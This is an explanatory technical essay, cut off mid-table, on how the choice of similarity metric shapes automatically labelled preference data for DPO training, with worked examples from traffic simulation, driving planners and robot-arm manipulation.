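# How the choice of similarity metric sets the values in automatically built preference data

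## How preferences are made from distance to a reference

Preference data is training data for machine-learning models in which each record holds an input, two possible outputs and a label for which output is better. Developers use it late in training, after a model has learned to imitate a large body of examples such as web text or recorded driving. A model trained by imitation learns from the bad examples as well as the good. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the best of its training data, not the average. Comparisons train the model to favour the better outputs. People can also often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

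Human comparisons are still slow and expensive, prohibitively so for some tasks. Someone comparing two simulations of a busy junction, for example, has to follow dozens of cars and pedestrians in each. But a dataset may already hold an example of good behaviour for every input, such as a human driver's path, a radiologist's report or a human translation. A program can use that example as the reference, measure how far each output is from it, and label the closer output as better. The similarity metric is the whole rule that turns an output and a reference into one number, and the resulting labels make up metric-built preference data. No person looks at the outputs, so whatever the labels imply about which differences matter, and how much, comes from the metric and the reference.

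### From distances to labels

The procedure is short:

1. Take an input $x$ with a reference $y^*$.
2. Sample $K$ outputs for $x$ from the model. These are the candidates $y_1, \dots, y_K$.
3. Compute the distance $d_k = d(y_k, y^*)$ of each candidate to the reference. (If the metric gives a similarity, where higher is better, put a minus sign in front.)
4. Take two candidates, label the one with the smaller distance as preferred and the other as rejected. The two form a preference pair.
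5. Do the same across the dataset, then train the model on the pairs.

Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, apply this recipe to simulated traffic. They use the reference only to rank the model's outputs and never include it in a pair. Some earlier methods did include it, treating the human demonstration as preferred and every model output as rejected. Tian and Goel object that this ignores the differences among the model's outputs, some of which are much better than others. They add that training may then pick up on any difference between human and model data, even one unrelated to quality. Ranking the model's outputs against each other avoids both problems, but it makes the labels depend on $d$, whereas the earlier methods needed no metric to label their pairs.

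$K$ candidates yield up to $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and the developer has to decide which to keep. A common method is to keep one pair per input, made up of the best-scoring and worst-scoring candidates. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this method on chat models, using scores from an existing reward model (a network trained to predict human judgments) instead of distances. It worked well with five candidates per prompt, but as they raised the number towards 200, results stopped improving and in several settings got worse. They then trained models on pairs picked in 21 different ways. Results were usually best when the rejected output scored about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than at the very bottom. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing outputs two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.18% on a standard test of instruction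 following, about three points more than pairing the best with the worst. Pairing outputs two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.63%. So two developers with the same metric and the same candidates can end up with quite different models if they pick pairs differently.

Many pipelines also drop near-ties. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe the way people explain events, takes the highest and lowest scores from an evaluator model and discards the pair if they differ by less than 0.5. It also filters out near-duplicates by word overlap, which indirectly introduces a second similarity metric.

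### Training on the pairs

Training needs an assumption about how labels relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden score $r$, the reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

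Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

The older way to use such pairs has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the model as it stood before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one stage is enough. Their argument begins from the known solution of the two-stage problem, in which $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one:

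$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that involves only the probabilities of the two models, with $y^+$ for the preferred output and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

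$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Lowering the loss raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones, and pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get the largest weight. Rafailov and colleagues already used machine-made labels in the original paper, where a sentiment classifier chose the preferred outputs in an experiment on film reviews.

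### What the labels carry over

The distance $d$ affects the model only through the labels, because the DPO loss does not include it. What the model can learn about distance therefore depends on how the program assigns the labels.

Suppose the program draws each label at random, following Bradley–Terry with minus the distance as the reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{s}\right)$$

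The number $s$ sets the noise. With a large $s$ the farther candidate often wins, and with a small $s$ it almost never does. DPO fits a probability of exactly this shape. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the fit is perfect only if

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = -\frac{d(y, y^*)}{s} + c(x)$$

The left side is the reward that DPO learns implicitly. It equals minus the distance, up to a scale and a constant that can differ from input to input. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the input to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the best model, so the constant does not matter. The scale is harder to interpret. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the noise in the labels and the strength of the penalty enter $\beta$ only as a ratio, so the value of $\beta$ alone does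 not determine either of them.

Solving the equation for the trained model gives $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-d(y,y^*)/(\beta s)}$. Two candidates at the same distance from the reference therefore keep the relative odds they had before training. A difference between candidates that does not affect this distance is an invariance of the metric, and in this idealised case training does not change how strongly the model favours one candidate over another that differs only in this way.

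Most pipelines use a cruder rule in which the closer candidate always wins. The resulting hard labels preserve only the order of the distances. Three candidates at distances 1, 2 and 10 get the same hard labels as three at 1, 9 and 10, although the middle candidate is close to the best in the first set and close to the worst in the second. Random labels with $s = 1$ would reflect this difference, because the closest candidate would beat the middle one 73% of the time in the first set and 99.97% of the time in the second.

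Noise in the comparisons adds information, because how often the worse candidate wins is a measure of the gap between the two. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for comparisons between sequences of actions. Noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry form reveal the size of reward differences, while noiseless ones reveal only how the sequences rank. They stress that the result needs unlimited data and noise of exactly this form.

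A Bradley–Terry model can still fit hard labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that multiplying the reward by a large number makes the predicted choices almost certain. But the fit never finishes, because every increase in the margin between the two outputs lowers the loss a little more. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) cites a warning by Azar and colleagues that DPO may, for this sort of reason, drift towards giving one fixed answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports their related claim that near-certain preferences lead DPO to overfit and to ignore the penalty for leaving the starting model.

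What stops the growth in practice is the training set-up. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that updates on a pair fade out once the gradient falls below some tolerance $\tau$. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, training then stops at

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

This formula does not include distance, so taken literally it gives a pair that differs slightly the same final margin as a pair that differs greatly. A real network shares its parameters across pairs and will only follow this roughly, so I would not rely on the formula for single examples. Kruzhilov's experiments do support its overall shape. On a 4-billion-parameter language model, the trained model moved farthest from its starting point at an intermediate $\beta$ of 0.002, less far at 0.01, and hardly at all at very small values.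 A minimum gap between the scores, like the 0.5 above, restores a little information about size, since every remaining pair is at least that far apart.

DPO also can only learn from comparisons, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls its main downside. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of outputs for each input and scores them. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely. If the score is the negative of the distance, the same metric can be used for training without any stored pairs, and the training depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores in a group as well as their order.

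### The parts of a metric

A similarity metric looks like a single choice but contains several:

- The features, meaning what the program measures about an output. People can pick them by hand (position, speed, tilt), or they can use an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network, the encoder, assigns to a text, image or state.
- The weights, which set how much each feature counts.
- The distance function for a single comparison, for example the squared difference, the absolute difference, or the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.
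- The aggregation, which combines many small comparisons into one number, over the words of a sentence or the moments of a movement.
- The reference. Another competent driver would have taken another path, and another translator would have chosen other words.

Two metrics for text show how differently people can fill in this list. BLEU, long the standard metric in machine translation, counts shared word sequences. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give it as

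$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $w_n$ is a weight (normally equal for all $n$, with $N = 4$), and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of candidate and reference. The factor BP lowers the score of candidates that are too short. Without it, a candidate with only two or three words likely to appear in the reference could score well.

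Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use a small example against BLEU. The reference is "people like foreign cars". One candidate, "consumers prefer imported cars", means the same, and the other, "people like visiting places abroad", does not. With sequences of up to two words the arithmetic fits on a line. The wrong candidate shares two of its five words and one of its four word pairs with the reference, so it scores $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.25} \approx 0.32$. The right one shares a single word and no word pair, and scores zero. A labelling program would mark the sentence about travel as preferred. (With the usual $N = 4$ both score zero unless the software smooths the counts, as the version that Chang and colleagues used does. An implementation detail can thus decide whether there is a preference at all.)

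BERTScore, the metric that Zhang and colleagues propose instead, compares embeddings of words or word pieces in their context. Let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the embeddings for the reference and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ those for the candidate, all of length one, so that the product $a_i \cdot b_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, a_i \cdot b_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, a_i \cdot b_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

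Recall $R$ falls when the candidate leaves something out, and precision $P$ falls when it adds something. If a developer labels pairs by $R$ alone, additions barely lower the score. An optional weight makes rare words count more. It is minus the logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the word, so a word in half of the sentences gets a weight of about 0.7 and a word in one of a hundred gets about 4.6. This is sensible for names and technical terms, but it also gives "not" a low weight wherever it is common, regardless of how much it changes the meaning.

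Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders and chose the layer of each whose scores best matched human ratings of translations. They also stretched the final scores linearly to make them easier to read. This preserves every ranking, so hard labels would not change, but labels sampled from a Bradley–Terry model would become less noisy because the gaps between scores grow.

### A robot carrying a cup

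An example with two features shows the effect of weights and units. A robot carries a cup along a path. In the reference, it stays exactly on the path and holds the cup level. Candidate A strays 10 cm from the path and tilts the cup 2 degrees, while candidate B strays 3 cm and tilts it 8 degrees. The distance to the reference is the squared deviation from the path plus $w$ times the squared tilt.

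| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centimetres, $w = 1$ | 100 + 4 = 104 | 9 + 64 = 73 | B |
| Centimetres, $w = 4$ | 100 + 16 = 116 | 9 + 256 = 265 | A |
| Metres, $w = 1$ | 0.01 + 4 = 4.01 | 0.0009 + 64 ≈ 64.00 | A |

The order flips where $100 + 4w = 9 + 64w$, at a weight of about 1.52. Below that weight the robot learns to keep to the path, and above it to keep the cup level. A developer who has thought about hot coffee might well choose a weight of 4. Recording deviation in metres instead of centimetres produces the same label, even if nobody decided that tilt matters more, because it divides the squared deviation by 10,000, which has the same effect on the ranking as a weight of 10,000 on tilt.

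The standard remedy is to divide each feature by its typical spread, which removes the units. Each feature's weight then depends on how much it varies in the dataset. If deviations spread by 5 cm and tilts by 3 degrees, A is preferred, but if tilts also spread by 5 degrees, B is preferred. A dataset from robots that wobble more would give tilt less weight, even though tilt matters just as much for the coffee.

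The choice of distance function also affects which option is preferred. With absolute instead of squared differences, the order flips at a weight of about 1.17, so at a weight of 1.3 squared differences favour B and absolute differences favour A. The way tilt is aggregated over time can also reverse the result. If A tilts by 2 degrees throughout, while B tilts by 8 degrees for one second in ten and is level for the rest, B has the lower average tilt (0.8 degrees against 2) but the higher maximum (8 degrees against 2). Which measure is right depends on how full the cup is, and neither takes that into account.

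This metric also omits speed, so candidates that differ only in speed tie. The omission may do no harm over a few rounds of training, but longer training can lead to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for stalls or falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how strong optimization can carry a model into regions where the measured objective only loosely constrains what it does. For example, a robot moving at a centimetre per second can keep deviation and tilt close to zero but deliver the coffee cold.

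## Traffic simulation: five features and their weights

Companies that build driverless cars test them in simulated traffic, where software moves the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The test is only useful if these road users behave like real ones. In March 2025 Tian and Goel, from the University of California, Berkeley and the driverless-car company Waymo, published a way to improve such a simulator using preference data built with a metric. Their metric works like the one for the robot with the cup, but it has five features instead of two. They also trained models on labels from several other metrics, so readers can compare how each metric changed the same starting model.

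The simulator is a small model with one million parameters. It takes a map and one second of recorded traffic and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users, in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step it picks one of 169 possible accelerations for each road user, as a language model picks the next word. Tian and Goel first trained it to imitate recorded drives. For each scene they then sampled 64 candidate simulations and paired the 16 closest to the recorded drive with the 16 farthest. Their training loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with a discount that can give later time steps less weight.

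Tian and Goel also measured how long human labelling takes. Five people compared 500 pairs of simulations, and needed 0.7 seconds per pair when the scene had one road user but 42 seconds when it had 80. They estimate that labelling the whole dataset this way would take one person about 633 days.

### Matching moments by optimal transport

The program describes each road user at each moment by five numbers: whether it is in a collision, its distance to the road boundary, its clearance to the nearest other road user, its control effort (how hard it accelerates or brakes) and its speed. Tian and Goel compare a candidate with the reference using optimal transport, which researchers had already applied to single robots. It matches moments in the candidate with moments in the reference so that the total difference is as small as possible. The more obvious method is to take the difference at each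 moment and average.

Suppose speed is the only feature and a drive has three moments. In the reference drive, a car stops for a pedestrian and then moves off again.

| | Speeds (m/s) | Average difference, moment by moment | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8, 0, 4 | | |
| Candidate A | 8, 4, 0 | (0 + 4 + 4) / 3 ≈ 2.67 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 8, 2, 4 | (0 + 2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67 | 0.67 |

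Candidate A has the same three speeds as the reference in a different order. Optimal transport matches 8 with 8, 4 with 4 and 0 with 0, so the difference is zero. For B, the best matching still pairs 2 with 0. The moment-by-moment rule therefore ranks B higher and optimal transport ranks A higher, even though A is still moving at 4 m/s while the pedestrian crosses. If A hits the pedestrian, the collision feature has to register it, because the speed comparison under optimal transport does not.

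The full distance applies this to every road user separately and adds up the results:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{t'=1}^{T} \mu_{t,t'}\; c\big(\phi^{i}_{t},\, \phi^{*i}_{t'}\big)$$

Here $\phi^{i}_{t}$ holds the five features of road user $i$ at moment $t$ of the candidate, $\phi^{*i}_{t'}$ holds those at moment $t'$ of the reference, and $c$ is the cost of matching the two. The table $\mu$ gives how much of each candidate moment is matched to each reference moment, and each of its rows and columns sums to $1/T$. Because these sums are equal, some optimal $\mu$ always pairs the moments one to one.

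Optimal transport is more tolerant of timing differences than a moment-by-moment comparison. A car that brakes half a second later than the recorded driver may be driving just as well, and the delay adds little to the optimal transport distance. The drawback is that the metric is also invariant to the order of events, except where a change of order shows up in another feature.

### What the weights trade off

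The weights are 10 for collision, 5 for distance to the road boundary, 2 for clearance, and 1 each for control effort and speed. Tian and Goel took the features from earlier work on driving, but they do not explain the weights. They call the cost an L2 cost and give no units. The simplest reading is a weighted sum of squared differences $\Delta$, in metres and metres per second:

$$c = 10\,\Delta_{\text{collision}}^2 + 5\,\Delta_{\text{boundary}}^2 + 2\,\Delta_{\text{clearance}}^2 + \Delta_{\text{effort}}^2 + \Delta_{\text{speed}}^2$$

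On this reading, a moment in collision counts as much as a moment in which the distance to the road boundary is off by 1.4 m, the clearance by 2.2 m, or the speed by 3.2 m/s.

Duration also matters, because the metric adds up differences across moments. A car that overlaps another for half a second is in collision for five moments, which adds 50 to the total before averaging, ignoring the change in clearance. A car that drives 1 m/s slower than the reference for all 80 moments adds 80. The program would therefore label the candidate with the collision as preferred. A hundred road users who are each 0.1 m/s too slow also add 80, so in a crowded scene many small errors can outweigh one crash. If the software multiplies each difference by its weight before squaring, the half-second collision adds 500 and the label is reversed. The published list of weights is consistent with either calculation.

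The metric is also symmetric, so a car that keeps one metre more clearance than the recorded driver is as far from the reference as one that keeps one metre less. The five features don't include traffic lights or position on the map, so a candidate that turns left where the reference turned right can tie with one that also turned right, if its speeds and clearances are similar.

Whether collisions deserve the largest weight depends on what the simulator is for. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that methods built to avoid collisions match what people prefer, but also remove behaviour that occurs on real roads, such as distracted driving. A simulator used to test how a driverless car copes with bad drivers needs to include them.

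Tian and Goel defend hand-picked features because the industry has tested them and a company can use them to push a model towards a specific goal, such as progress. Learned features might contain more information but could also pick up accidental patterns. However, Tian and Goel did not train models with different weights, so their experiments show what happens when features are absent but not whether a weight of 10 is better than a weight of 5. A developer can also postpone choosing the weights. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a simulator with separate reward channels that users can adjust when they run it.

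### Labels from positions and labels from features

The standard measure of closeness in this field is average displacement error (ADE), the distance in metres between simulated and recorded positions, averaged over road users and time steps. A variant, minADE, takes the lowest ADE among several simulations of the same scene. ADE has no weights to set, but choosing it still means judging simulations only by position, so a one-metre error towards a pedestrian counts the same as a one-metre error away from one.

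Tian and Goel measured the results with minADE and with the realism score from Waymo's public benchmark, which Montali and colleagues describe. A simulator generates 32 versions of each scene. For each of nine measurements, including speed, acceleration, collisions and distance to the road edge, the benchmark software builds a histogram from the 32 versions and uses it to estimate the probability of the recorded value. A weighted average of these probabilities gives a score between 0 and 1. Waymo's researchers also set these weights by hand, and in the 2023 version they gave collisions and road departures double weight to promote safety.

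Tian and Goel report a kinematic score for speeds and accelerations, an interactive score for behaviour towards other road users, and a map score for staying on the road.

| Training | Realism | Kinematic | Interactive | Map | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.721 | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.815 | 1.398 |
| Labels by ADE | 0.714 | 0.393 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 1.379 |
| Labels by all five features | 0.739 | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 | 1.413 |
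| Labels by collision only | 0.724 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 1.527 |
| Labels by progress only | 0.710 | 0.421 | 0.760 | 0.812 | 1.483 |
| Labels by comfort only | 0.705 | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.820 | 1.581 |

Labels based on ADE brought the simulated road users about two centimetres closer to their recorded positions but made the traffic less realistic. Nearly all of the loss in realism was in the kinematic score, meaning that the cars moved less like real cars. Labels based on the five features raised realism by 0.018 but worsened minADE by 1.5 cm.

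An experiment without any training suggests why. Tian and Goel sampled 128 simulations per scene, ranked them by one of the two distances, and measured the realism of successive groups of 32. Realism improved as ADE went from poor to middling, but lowering ADE further brought no significant gain. Distance in features tracked realism over a wider range. Montali and colleagues had already criticised ADE because a driver usually has several realistic options. A car that waits two seconds longer at a junction and then drives off at 10 m/s ends up 20 metres from its recorded position without having done anything wrong. But they also found that simulators with a lower minADE tended to score higher on realism, so closeness in position is of some use for comparing quite different simulators.

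Much of the gain from the metric depended on the model also learning from the rejected candidates. When Tian and Goel trained the model only to imitate the 32 closest candidates by the five-feature distance, realism reached just 0.723, because this training made the bad candidates more likely along with the good ones.

### Checking the scores

The published table contains an error. It lists the same three component scores (0.415, 0.786 and 0.867) for Tian and Goel's model trained on five-feature labels and for Trajeglish, a simulator with 35 million parameters, but different realism scores, 0.739 and 0.721. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) lists scores for seven simulators on the 2024 version of the benchmark, and these fit a weighted average of 20% kinematic, 45% interactive and 35% map. With these weights, the duplicated scores give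 0.740, which fits the 0.739 listed for Tian and Goel's model but not the 0.721 listed for Trajeglish. The Trajeglish row is therefore unusable. *Trajeglish* (2023) reports a realism score of 0.534, but on an older version of the benchmark, so that figure cannot replace the one in the table.

The same arithmetic gives 0.719 for the starting model instead of the printed 0.721, so differences of about 0.002 in this table mean little. The gain from 0.721 to 0.739 is much larger, and about 85% of it comes from the map score. This is somewhat surprising, since collisions have twice the weight of distance to the road boundary. How much the model improves on a feature evidently depends on more than the feature's weight, including how much the candidates differ in that feature and how much room the starting model has to improve.

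*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* lists a score of 0.833 for recorded drives submitted as if they were simulations. Preference training thus closed roughly a sixth of the gap between the starting model's score and that of real traffic. The trained model's score was still below the 0.747 that *BehaviorGPT* (2024) reports for a model with three million parameters.

A larger problem is that the realism score is not independent of the metric. Tian and Goel state that the features in their metric also enter the realism score. They correctly add that the two are computed differently, since the metric compares one candidate with the recorded drive, while the score measures how probable the recorded drive is given 32 simulations. But both include collisions, speed and distance to the road edge, and both leave out where a car was heading. Training on each kind of label gave the better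 result on the measure closest to it, minADE for ADE labels and realism for feature labels. The results show that the model learned what the labels contained, but not that people would find the new traffic more realistic.

Tian and Goel collected human judgments that could have settled this. Five participants ranked the 500 pairs by how realistic the simulations looked compared with their own driving experience. The paper reports how long this took, but not how often the participants agreed with the metric. It acknowledges that the metric does not always correlate with human preference, and that the relationship depends heavily on the features.

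### One feature at a time

The single-feature models show what each part of the metric contributes. With collision as the only feature, the interactive score was the highest in the table, but the kinematic score fell to 0.389 and minADE worsened by 13 cm. The cars avoided each other but moved less naturally. Overall realism was 0.724, barely above the starting model's. Tian and Goel suggest that the starting model already drove reasonably well but did not account for collisions, so this feature addressed its main fault.

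The model trained on progress alone had the best kinematic score, 0.421, but a worse interactive score, 0.760. Training on comfort alone worsened the results most, lowering the interactive score to 0.744 and raising minADE to 1.581 m. Tian and Goel attribute the lower realism of both models to more collisions. A smooth ride can match the recorded one in acceleration and still go straight through another car, and a comfort-only metric would not reflect the collision.

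These results are better evidence than the overall comparison, despite the shared features, because circularity cannot explain why a model gets worse on a measurement that its labels left out. Training on the collision-only labels, which omitted speed, made speeds less realistic, and training on the comfort-only labels, which omitted collisions, made behaviour towards others less realistic. In the idealised case from the previous section, training leaves the model's odds unchanged along an invariance, but here the omitted qualities got worse. One possible reason is that features are correlated among the candidates (a car that brakes abruptly avoids more collisions), so labels on one feature indirectly favour a change in another.

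### Preferring the human every time

The older approach, which always prefers the human demonstration to the model's outputs, needs no metric. Tian and Goel trace it to self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. In Tian and Goel's test, with the same 16 pairs per scene, it gave a realism of 0.720 and a minADE of 1.539 m. Realism hardly changed, and positions ended up farther from the recorded ones.

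The likelihoods suggest a reason. After imitation training, the model already considered the recorded drives far more likely than its own samples. Preference training raised their likelihood further and hardly affected the samples, good or bad. Asked to order two samples, the model agreed with the five-feature distance 52% of the time, close to chance, against 84% for the model trained on that distance. (The second figure is unsurprising, since the model had learned from exactly this ordering.)

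A model can also learn a metric when nobody specifies one. In a separate experiment, Tian and Goel trained a classifier to tell recorded drives from simulated ones, and it was right 83% of the time. When they used it to rank simulations, it gave one with human-like behaviour but slightly zigzagging paths a 19% chance of being preferred, and one in which cars got stuck on the road an 88% chance. Real cars move smoothly and the simulated cars jitter, so smoothness was the easiest way to tell them apart. The classifier had in effect learned a metric with a very large weight on smoothness.

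This is a good reason to be cautious about demonstration-versus-sample pairs, but it doesn't fully test SPIN, which draws new samples from the model as it improves. Tian and Goel took their samples from the starting model.

### How many pairs, and how much training

With only half a pair per scene on average, preference training lowered realism below that of the starting model. With more pairs, training raised realism, and the gains kept growing as the number rose towards 16 per scene. Tian and Goel also tracked how far each model had moved from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At the same divergence, models trained on more pairs improved more. Even with many pairs, realism eventually fell as the model moved further from the starting model.

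They interpret this as over-optimization and cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. That fits the decline after long training, but the harm from very small datasets may have a simpler cause. A model can memorise accidental details of a few pairs even when the metric behind them is perfect. More pairs help prevent memorisation but cannot fix the metric, because they all come from the same five features and weights. The realism score would miss a decline in anything that both it and the metric leave out.

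### Is closeness to the human path safe?

All the metrics so far measure closeness to what a human did. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveDPO* that this is a poor signal for safety. They study the driverless car itself, which plans its next four seconds from camera and laser data. When a car overtakes, a path only slightly beside the human one can end in a collision. The direction of the error also matters. If the human driver brakes hard, a car that ends up two metres further forward may hit the vehicle in front, while one that stops two metres earlier is usually safe. Squared error treats these two errors as equal, and so do the clearance and speed terms in Tian and Goel's metric.

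Their alternative combines closeness with a rule-based score from a simulator:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. The first two multiply the rest of the score, so a path that gets zero for collisions gets zero overall, regardless of its progress or comfort. In Tian and Goel's weighted sum, enough small improvements elsewhere can compensate for a crash.

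Shang and colleagues trained one model only on closeness to the human path and another only on these rules. Scored by the same rules, the first got 82.5 out of 100 and the second got 87.2. A model trained on both signals got 88.8. The human path was still useful because the rules-only model made more progress but caused more collisions and left less time to react.

They then added preference pairs. The preferred path is the one with the best combined score. The rejected path is the one closest to the human path among those with a low safety score, which reverses Tian and Goel's use of closeness. This is meant to teach the model to tell safe paths from unsafe ones that resemble them. Training on these pairs raised the score to 90.0, compared with 89.3 for pairs of the best and worst paths. Here again, they used the same score to label the pairs and to evaluate the result. On another benchmark,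 Bench2Drive, the model successfully completed 30.6% of routes, against 30.0% for the best of the four other systems compared, a much less impressive lead.

Closeness to the recorded path can still help a traffic simulator. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) reports results for a method in which the model simulates a scene and, from its likeliest next moves, the one closest to the recorded path is chosen. The model then learns from these corrected drives. This raised realism from 0.7814 to 0.7846 on the 2025 version of the benchmark. The paper's own method adds reinforcement learning on the realism score and reached 0.7858, so closeness to the path accounts for most of the total gain. DPO, by contrast, lowered realism from 0.7734 to 0.7682 in the paper's tests on a small set of scenes.

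This does not fit easily with the harm from ADE labels in Tian and Goel's experiments. Timing may explain the difference. A correction at every step teaches the model to recover from small errors before they grow. Ranking complete eight-second drives by ADE mostly separates candidates that made the recorded drivers' decisions from those that made different ones, and many of the different decisions may have been just as good. The rejected candidates do not explain the harm, because realism also fell, to 0.715, when Tian and Goel only imitated the candidates with the lowest ADE.

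## Robot manipulation: which images look alike and whether order counts

A traffic simulator stores the position and speed of every car, so Tian and Goel could choose five features and weight them by hand. For a robot arm, often only camera images are available. A metric for robot video therefore needs a distance between two images and a rule for which candidate image to compare with which reference image. The reference here is a demonstration, usually recorded while a person steered the robot.

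Researchers have varied each of these parts while leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Most of them measure competence, by how often the robot completes its task. A metric can also change how the robot does a task it can already do, such as whether it picks up a cup by the handle or the rim, and this is closer to a difference in values.

### Distances between images

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly because a shadow can change more pixels than a missing screw. Developers usually pass both images through an encoder instead and measure the distance between the embeddings. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) lists several such systems. VIP learns embeddings in which the distance to an image of the finished task can serve as a reward, and RoboCLIP compares the robot's video with a demonstration video or a written description.

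*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a generic encoder can fail. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated arm by reinforcement learning, with closeness to two demonstration videos as the only reward. Their encoder was ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs. In one task, the arm had to move a brown block into a hole, but it typically failed by moving to the hole as demonstrated and leaving the block behind. Fu and colleagues explain that the block was almost the same colour as the table, so the encoder sometimes failed to capture it. As a result, the similarity score barely changed with the block's position. In other tasks the arm copied the movement but failed to pick up a red block or a blue stick, so colour is probably not the whole explanation.

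ResNet-50 gave better final results than the smaller ResNet-18, but the even larger ResNet-152 did about the same as ResNet-50. How the encoder is trained may matter more than its size. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) tested how precisely a small added network could recover the positions of the arm and the objects from different embeddings. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting video, did better than DINOv2 and SigLIP, which learn from still images. However, an embedding can contain a block's position even when that position has almost no effect on the distance between embeddings. If 3 of an embedding's 500 numbers depend on the block and 300 depend on the arm, the arm will usually determine which images count as similar.

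### Learning the distance from people's rankings

Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), introduced in *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), uses human judgments to change those weights. The user ranks three videos of the robot by preference. If the order is $i$, $j$, $k$, training treats $j$ as more similar to $i$ than $k$ is, and adjusts the encoder so that its distances fit these judgments under the Bradley–Terry model. The distance is the optimal transport distance from the traffic section, computed on embeddings of single images. In the simulated experiments, training changed only the last layer of a ResNet-18, which turns the network's existing features into 32 numbers. Learning from rankings thus roughly replaces choosing the weights by hand, as Tian and Goel did in the traffic study. The trained encoder is then used to compute a reward, which is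 closeness to the best-matching of ten demonstrations.

The first experiments used simulated users, whose rankings came from a hidden formula. In one task, a robot arm had to push two blocks to a goal area, and the user wanted it to push them together instead of one at a time. A harder version added distracting objects, and the user cared only about the rectangular blocks. Tian and colleagues used 150 rankings and compared RAPL with several ready-made encoders, using optimal transport with all of them. They also trained a conventional reward model, which maps an image straight to a score, on the same rankings. The table gives each reward's rank correlation with the hidden formula over 100 videos (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none).

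| Source of the reward | Two blocks | With distractors |
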